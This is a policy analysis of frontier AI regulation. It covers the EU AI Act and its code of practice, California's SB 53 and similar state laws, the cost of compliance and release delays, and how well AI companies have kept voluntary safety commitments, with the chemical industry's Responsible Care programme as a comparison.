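The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and a separate code explains how to meet them. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

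The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. A signatory promises to write a safety framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and follow it. Before releasing a model, it normally sends the office a report on the model's risks and why they are acceptable. The code also calls for independent evaluators in many cases. First reports of serious incidents are due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

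Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, which did not sign, must show its compliance with the Act some other way. Companies benefit from signing because they know in advance what the AI Office will look for, and because the Commission must take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. They also had good reason to cooperate because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the drafters had failed to produce an adequate code.

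The Act gave companies a year, until 2 August 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly those covering high-risk uses such as AI in hiring, but it did not change the August date. In July 2026 Arnold and Llerena expected the Act to be enforced far sooner than most American laws.

The Commission's powers under the Act are much broader than the California attorney general's under SB 53. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

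### Borrowing an outside standard

The European code is partly a stopgap. Once European standards bodies write a formal standard for these duties and the Commission accepts it, a company that follows the standard will be legally presumed to comply. A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create that presumption.

American states already refer to outside standards in their laws. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed the latest version of NIST's risk management profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework. NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance, and the Texas law gives companies a legal reason to follow it without copying any of its text into the statute.

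SB 53 contains a stronger version, though California may never use it. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A company can then choose to follow the federal document instead, but it violates California law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. So a voluntary federal guide could become binding on the companies that opt for it.

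A legislature that uses this method has to decide which edition of the standard it means. If it names the 2026 edition, the law becomes outdated when the standard changes. If it accepts whatever edition is current, the standards body can change companies' legal obligations without a vote in the legislature. The standard also has to be specific enough to enforce. Because NIST's general framework leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, a law that referred to it could require a careful process but not a safe result.

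*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposed a more precise standard based on "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Companies could first agree on a list of these skills through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. National or international standards organisations could then refine it. Safety frameworks and laws could refer to the resulting list, which would make different companies' thresholds comparable. The plan depends on experts agreeing which skills lead to which dangers, and new training methods could give a model a dangerous ability by an unexpected route.

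### From a pledge in Seoul to a legal duty

Safety frameworks have moved further from promise to law than any other voluntary practice in frontier AI. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks and define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable. They also promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, though a company that missed the deadline risked only criticism.

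Shortly before the Paris summit, Pistillo noted that regulators might write the frameworks into law, and a draft of the European code already required one. The final code was published in July 2025. That September, California's legislature justified its own law by saying that although the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Since January 2026, Californian law has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework, whether or not it made commitments in Seoul. A similar requirement takes effect in New York in 2027 and in Illinois in 2028.

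California's SB 53 extended the promise to companies that had never made it and added a penalty for breaking it, but left out the most important part. In Seoul the companies also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 requires only that a company describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company that includes a stopping rule in its framework must follow the rule for as long as it stays there, but a company that leaves one out breaks no law.

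### Weak frameworks, faithfully followed

Critics object that a law of this kind rewards companies for promising little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Pistillo collected similar complaints about the early voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's, for example, described dangerous help with weapons as "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase reasonable observers could interpret differently.

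Verification is also weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A company can also loosen its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change. This is a realistic concern. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their commitments.

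Defenders reply that a published framework is a starting point. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argued that requiring transparency is the right way to begin when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Once frameworks are public, outsiders can compare them, and legislators can see what the most careful company manages to do and then require the rest to do the same.

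Audits partly answer the objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described the Illinois law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. An audit should catch a company that ignores its own framework. But an auditor may truthfully report that a company fully complies with a weak framework, and readers could mistake that report for proof that the model is safe.

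Someone other than the company has to set a framework's minimum contents if weak frameworks are to be fixed. The European code does some of this, because outside experts wrote its commitments and the AI Office can question a framework that falls short. California's November proposals would do it more directly. The objection is therefore strong against SB 53 as it stands but much weaker against co-regulation in general. Under this remedy, though, the state must decide what is adequate, a difficult judgement that legislators hoped to leave to companies until the science matured.

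### Whether companies would stop volunteering

Another worry is that turning promises into law will discourage new ones. If a company considers promising to delay any release by a month when an outside tester finds a serious flaw, its lawyers may advise a vaguer promise or none, because breaking a promise made in a framework under SB 53 is illegal as well as embarrassing. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives every developer a reason to soften any sentence in its framework that a watchdog could quote.

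The same incentive affects testing. Arnold and Llerena warned that a company gains by skipping a risk assessment or doing it less rigorously if it must report only when it carries one out and no law sets a minimum for the assessment. California's duty to send summaries of "any assessment" of risks from internal use could create this incentive. The statute requires the framework to address internal use but does not specify how thorough an assessment must be.

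Their remedy is to set a minimum for everyone, so that a company cannot avoid a duty by looking less carefully. A common minimum also protects the company that volunteers first, because its competitors have to meet the same requirements. Legislators can also make candour less risky. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and does not punish a false statement made reasonably and in good faith. Arnold and Llerena also suggested letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer would not suffer for finding a problem that its rivals had not looked for.

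Events since these laws passed give the worry only limited support. Most leading Western developers signed the European code knowing that a regulator would use it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but it later asked for the law to be stricter. It also disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack when state law arguably did not require it to. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days earlier, though, so OpenAI might have had trouble staying silent. A chilling effect could also be hard to detect, because outsiders cannot see the promises that companies decided not to make.

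Legislators could require a framework, incident reports and an audit while leaving closer cooperation voluntary, such as the UK institute's early access to prototype safeguards. SB 53 already does something similar on a small scale by encouraging developers to disclose more than industry best practice without penalizing those that do not.

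## Do binding rules slow innovation?

A rule can slow innovation in several ways. Complying takes money and staff time, and the rule may delay a product or keep it out of a country. It may also discourage people from starting firms, or push research abroad or toward different inventions. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a company that can easily afford the paperwork may still lose a great deal from a three-month delay.

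The largest studies of firms and products are about labour and privacy law. There is less evidence on AI, and it is newer, because most laws on frontier models have applied for less than two years.

### French firms just below 50 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) uses this jump to estimate how the rules affect innovation, measured by patents. The data cover 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007, each with 10 to 100 employees when it entered the sample.

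A successful invention usually makes a firm grow. For a firm with 48 employees, growing to 50 brings the extra obligations, so an invention is worth less to it than to a firm with 30. If the rules discourage innovation, the effect should be strongest just below the threshold. As this predicts, the economists found that the share of firms holding a patent generally rose with size but dipped just before 50 employees. Above 50, the share rose more slowly than it did among smaller firms. The economists did not find this pattern in British or American data.

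Firms near the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rules, so the economists also looked at sudden changes in foreign demand. A French firm that already sold car parts to China, for example, would gain through no effort of its own when Chinese buyers wanted more cars. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a rise in demand generally led to more patents two years later, but the effect was much weaker for firms with 45 to 49 employees.

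Aghion and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and cut total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to incremental patents, with no fall in radical inventions, which they identified from later citations or the novelty of the patent's text. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to aim for a big gain. The rules also shifted patenting toward labour-saving automation.

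The study measures how much firms invent and in what direction, but not whether products arrive late or research moves abroad. The dip below 50 employees is visible in the data, while the 5.7% figure also depends on the model's assumptions.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out more than a third of the available apps and that the rate of new entries fell by 47.2%. This is the most direct evidence on whether a digital rule leads to fewer new products, although it counts apps rather than firms.

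The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the losses included apps that many people would have used. Developers apparently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law deterred good ones along with bad ones. In the economists' model, consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, eventually falls by 32%. That figure leaves out any benefit from privacy that users do not notice.

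Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) thought the paper had missed a more likely cause, Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. More than a month before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way.

This objection is strong against the finding about exit but weaker against the finding about entry. Janßen and colleagues showed that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably did reduce entry, but it is hard to know by how much because the law applies to anyone who handles EU residents' data,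 which leaves few unaffected apps for comparison.

### Rules that prompted innovation

In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that a well-designed regulation, for example one that protects the environment, can prompt inventions that more than repay the cost of compliance. Economists now call this the Porter hypothesis. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article that opposes loosening AI rules to win a race, cites a large 2018 study in which strict but flexible regulation typically raised productivity. Flexibility matters because a firm can look for a cheaper way to comply only if the rule leaves the method open.

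The article's other evidence is less convincing. It cites financial firms that raised 15% more funding and were 50% more likely to raise capital after joining a regulatory programme. The figures appear to come from Britain's "sandbox", where the regulator supervises selected firms as they test new products. They are good evidence for helping firms through existing rules, but limited evidence about the effect of adding new ones. The article also presents a survey of investors in digital assets as early data on AI regulation.

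Studies of labour law point in both directions, according to a review by Aghion and colleagues. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2013) found that stronger job protection increased innovation, both in a comparison of four rich countries and across American states that adopted protections at different times. They argued that employees put more effort into new ideas when an employer cannot use the threat of dismissal to take the gains. But Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007) used the same differences between states and found falls in productivity and employment. Innovation rose when Spain relaxed a labour rule that depended on firm size.

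These results do not show that regulation generally helps or harms innovation. The French and Spanish rules penalised growth past a certain size, and removing that kind of penalty seems to help. A badly placed threshold could give a safety duty on frontier models a similar flaw, but the duty could encourage better testing methods if it left developers free to choose how to meet it.

### What compliance with an AI law costs

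Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely, mainly because they cover different duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives costs of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and up to 17% on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the 17% figure to 2021 work by Laurer and colleagues, done before legislators added the duties on general-purpose models. That figure is therefore a poor guide to a frontier developer's compliance costs.

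In 2024, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance would cost roughly $600,000 upfront and another $100,000 a year for each "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance for general-purpose models. The estimate comes from an advocate, a non-profit that argued for stricter rules, but the calculations are published with it. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the analysis allowed €362,500 for five extra staff over three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the cost rose to about €1.4 million, but this was only 0.07% of an investment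 of nearly €2 billion.

The percentage for the larger model understates the burden of compliance because the investment includes buying all the chips, which a company can use again for later models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of that size costs about $100 million, and compliance would cost between 1% and 2% of that. The Future Society based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft, which was stricter than the alternatives then under negotiation. It also left out safety work that it expected companies to do anyway. Even if its estimate were several times too low, compliance would not be a large expense for a frontier developer.

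Smaller firms have more reason to complain. KI Bundesverband (2026), the lobby group for Germany's AI industry, called the Act's burdens on start-ups disproportionate and quoted a mid-sized company that had put "enormous resources" into staff and consultants. A lobby group will choose examples that suit its case, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also reported that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected, because standards and guidance for high-risk systems were missing. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the newsletter AI Central.

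Eunews (2025) reported an official EU estimate that lighter AI Act requirements for small and mid-sized companies, including shorter technical documentation, should save at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers a whole package of digital rules, so it does not measure the cost of the AI Act.

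Most American estimates are in hours. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of advanced models and expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, the most the department thought the rule would cover. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) noted that three industry associations considered the estimate much too low. One executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company, but she runs a cryptocurrency payments firm, not an AI developer.

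California's SB 53 should add less work than a count of compliance hours implies, because the largest developers already did some of what it requires. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer meets the law's duty to publish a transparency report if it already discloses the required information in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

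### The same cost for a large developer and a small one

A deliberately high estimate shows how much a company's size matters. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. Chatbot answers are weak evidence, and the top of the range is probably too high for the final law because legislators later removed that version's outside audits.

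California's economists valued lawyers' time at $100.61 an hour when they assessed a different rule. At that rate, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. At $395 an hour, the market rate Rinehart found for some software engineers, the same hours cost about $1.11 million. The companies below are hypothetical.

| Company | Yearly revenue | $283,000 as a share of revenue | $1.11 million as a share of revenue |
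|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | $2 million | 14% | 55% |
| Developer just above California's threshold | $500 million | 0.06% | 0.22% |
| Leading developer | $10 billion | 0.003% | 0.011% |

The law could ruin a small firm if it applied to developers of every size. A threshold of $500 million in revenue exempts the firm from the duties placed on large developers, which reduces its compliance costs almost to zero.

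A computing threshold would also usually spare a firm with $2 million in revenue, because such a firm can seldom pay for a $100 million training run. But if a start-up with that revenue and rich investors spends $100 million on a model that passes the threshold, it owes the full $1.11 million. That is 55% of its revenue but about 1% of its training bill, so the cost would probably not stop the project. A revenue threshold would spare the start-up most of that cost. New York first defined large developers by computing power and then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

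The French result raises the question of whether a company would stay small to avoid the $500 million threshold. A company at the threshold with a 10% profit margin would earn $50 million. The higher compliance cost of $1.11 million would be 2.2% of that profit, close to the 2.6% that Aghion and colleagues estimated for French firms, so a few companies might hesitate to grow past the threshold. But compliance costs are mostly fixed. At $10 billion in revenue and the same margin, they would be about 0.1% of profit, so a company that expects to grow that large has little reason to stay below the threshold.

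Delay can cost a large developer far more than paperwork. If the $10 billion company expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each month of waiting costs it about $83 million, or 75 times the higher compliance estimate. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report, so its low costs are a poor basis for estimating the cost of a licensing law that makes them wait for approval.

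### Models that reached Europe late

The best evidence on delay comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) compares the European and American release dates of 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its models in the EU and 15% in the UK.

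The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, mostly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The researchers inferred the causes from public sources, and some companies may have blamed regulators for delays caused by a shortage of computing power.

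Reports on this study differed in emphasis. Markeviciute (2026) wrote for Euronews that EU data protection rules were stalling AI adoption and leaving 11% of releases delayed or blocked, although the 11% also includes delays with other causes. The headline of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, ruled out the AI Act as a cause. GovAI more cautiously found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. Its data included only ten months in which the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. The Act may also have caused some delays that public sources did not reveal, and the study does not show what companies have done since August 2026.

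Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet delays were more common in the EU. GovAI attributes this to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If that is right, clear guidance could prevent some of the delay without weakening the law. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the four companies delayed no public release in either market.

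Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the highest-ranked model, and British users never had to wait for it. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was ranked first, although developers could build on it from the day of the American release. Some consumer products took longer. Meta's social network Threads reached the EU five months after the United States (Euronews, 2025), probably because of privacy concerns. CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that Apple's AI features and ChatGPT's advanced voice mode eventually arrived. Věra Jourová, the EU commissioner who led work on the GDPR, defended waiting "one, two months, half a year" to make sure that innovations do people good.

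### After California's law took effect

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and has not visibly stopped releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex the following month, and Anthropic released new Mythos models later in the year. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law, which it probably would not have done if compliance had slowed it much. A large company may also welcome a rule that is harder on its competitors, though SB 53's revenue threshold limits that advantage.

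None of this evidence shows what would have happened without SB 53. Nearly every leading developer offers its models in California, so researchers have no unregulated group for comparison. GovAI's method measures delays from the American release date, so it would not detect a delay that SB 53 caused everywhere. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect yet.

There is even less evidence that rules drive research abroad. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2018), another study in Aghion and colleagues' review, found larger high-tech sectors in less regulated countries, but those countries differ in many other ways. According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American companies' costs. A cost like that could lead a company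 to train its models elsewhere, but the AI Act would still apply to the company if it sold in the EU.

### How far the older findings apply to frontier AI

The French firms had between 10 and 100 employees when they entered the data, and many of the app developers were probably small too. Fewer than ten developers had trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* appeared in early 2025. For these few large developers, a fixed compliance cost is trivial, and the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out. The 47% fall in app entry and the 5.7% fall in French innovation are therefore not good estimates of the effect of a law that covers only frontier developers.

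Both findings are more relevant to the many smaller companies that build products on frontier models. Like app developers, they cannot easily predict which product will succeed, so a rule that deters half of them would probably deter some of the best. This is a stronger argument against broad rules such as the AI Act's high-risk duties than against SB 53.

The GDPR delayed frontier models from some of the world's richest companies. Uncertainty about what the law allowed seems to have caused the delays, since these companies could afford to comply. A safety law that required a model to be "safe" without explaining how a developer could show it might cause the same problem, however high its revenue threshold.

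### Whether voluntary testing also causes delay

A test takes the same time under a law as under a voluntary agreement, from a week or two to several weeks under the UK institute's plan. If the $10 billion company in the example delayed its model for a month to let an institute finish testing, it would lose $83 million in either case.

In practice the added wait is often shorter, because testers can work while the company prepares its launch. The company can also stop waiting at any time, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Voluntary testing probably causes less delay than a licence would, but this is partly because a company in a hurry can skip it.

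Governments can also restrict a model without an AI safety law. GovAI reported that American export controls led Anthropic to pull two models in 2026, the widely available Fable and the restricted Mythos. It judged that US national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Companies also chose to limit several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected users, which has the same effect as a ban for an excluded European hospital or software firm.

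## Do companies keep promises that no law enforces?

A company can abandon a voluntary commitment once it becomes expensive to keep. It is hard to measure how often AI companies do this, because most of their promises concern work that outsiders cannot see, and few specify what would count as keeping them. The most thorough attempt to measure it covers the promises that leading companies made to the White House in 2023. The chemical and nuclear industries have much longer records, and researchers could compare chemical companies' promises with their measured pollution.

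### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. All said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers each answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question asked about.

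The average score was 53%, or 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 25 points and Apple last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Part of that gap exists because the White House asked for nearly the same commitments from every company, including some that develop few models of their own.

| Commitment | Average score |
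|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights differ because the paper gives Palantir no marks in one place and full marks in another. Ten of the other fifteen companies scored zero. The highest average, 92%, is inflated because half the companies had no models that produce audio or images and mostly got full marks automatically. The eight that did have such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

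A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security might want to hide the details from thieves, and it had never promised to publish them. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards to outsiders who report flaws, where eight companies scored zero, because a reward attracts reports only if people know about it. Nor does it excuse a zero for public reporting, which the companies had promised to do. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models, but only five got the point for reporting their safety evaluations.

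Some scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues found parts of the commitments so vague that they gave companies credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signers' business practices already fit the commitments better. The clearest possible change is in information sharing with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for it, based on agreements they signed with the US institute a year after the pledge.

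One remedy would be for companies to publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part. Anthropic already keeps a page that lists its promises alongside its actions. The accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is too recent for a comparable study.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At least four of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 failed to do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found only twelve companies in the world with a published framework. Some of those twelve may not have signed in Seoul, in which case more than four signers failed. xAI, one of the signers, had only a draft by the deadline. It said it would finish within three months but took until August.

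Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Grades ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the grades measure only what a company wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. But a company that matched the highest grade on each criterion would score 54%, so most developers could promise far more than they do by adopting what other companies' frameworks already contain.

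All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. For drastic steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors' models, so if one company lowered its standard, the others could lower theirs too. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

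Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better suited to companies' internal use than to outside accountability. They graded the frameworks before February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its own, which had been the first.

Vague wording also makes it harder to tell whether companies keep their promises. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise without ever pausing. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous. So a short list of proven breaches is weak evidence that companies are behaving well.

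### Late and missing safety reports

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a report on a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the March version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said none was needed because the model was not at the frontier.

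Both explanations depend on which models the promise covered. The first White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. OpenAI had a reasonable case, since it already offered stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's case was weaker, because it had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model and people could use it from the first day, whatever Google called the release. The delay was short, but a safety report is most useful before people start relying on a model.

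### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most demanding promise of any large developer and later withdrew it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. If the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and versions from October 2024 allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures.

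Anthropic kept the commitments in the policy that came due. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards (ASL-3), which includes classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but applied the safeguards anyway. Anthropic (2026) said these measures came at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

The promise to pause disappeared in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons:

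- **Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Governments had done less than it expected.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. American policy had instead moved toward competitiveness and growth.
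- **No company could provide the later safeguards alone.** Anthropic cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

An executive told *TIME* more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Company A is in the same position in the two-developer example, where it gets nothing if it tests and company B doesn't.

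The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models, and in some circumstances outside experts will review it with few or no redactions. Outsiders can learn more from regular risk reports than from a pause clause that nobody has used, but a report does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

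Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought it had, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the policy was always open to revision, and the company announced and explained the change before reaching the levels where the clause was likely to matter. The change was therefore more a withdrawal than a breach. However, the difference is small for someone who had relied on the promise, because a promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing is expensive.

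Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and late May 2026. It still calls the policy voluntary and uses other documents, including a separate compliance framework, to meet the state and European laws that now require one.

Anthropic's record is consistent with the simple explanation that the company kept its promises when it could do so without much sacrifice, and gave up the one that might have lost it its place among the leaders. One company's history cannot prove this. Chemical companies and nuclear operators have made similar promises for decades, and researchers have studied what happened.

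### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against the whole American chemical industry, including companies with good safety records. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes covering matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Every member of the association had to adopt it.

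The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. A company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

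King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. This was possible because American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size making a given type of product. They then measured each company's performance by how far its plants' pollution was above or below that figure.

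Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. They had more to gain from it because it made all members look alike to the public. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

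The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period, so a trade association could truthfully have reported great progress. Only the comparison with non-members showed that Responsible Care probably caused little of the decline. Frontier AI has no similar comparison group, because nearly every leading developer has made some version of the same promises.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Economists' estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had fewer accidents. This may be because an accident is costly for the plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, AI developers would be more likely to keep promises that protect their own business, such as securing model weights, than promises that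 mainly protect strangers. The low public score for weight security does not obviously fit this prediction, though companies may be doing more than they disclose.

Critics of Responsible Care blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant average effect on accidents across 1,136 plants.

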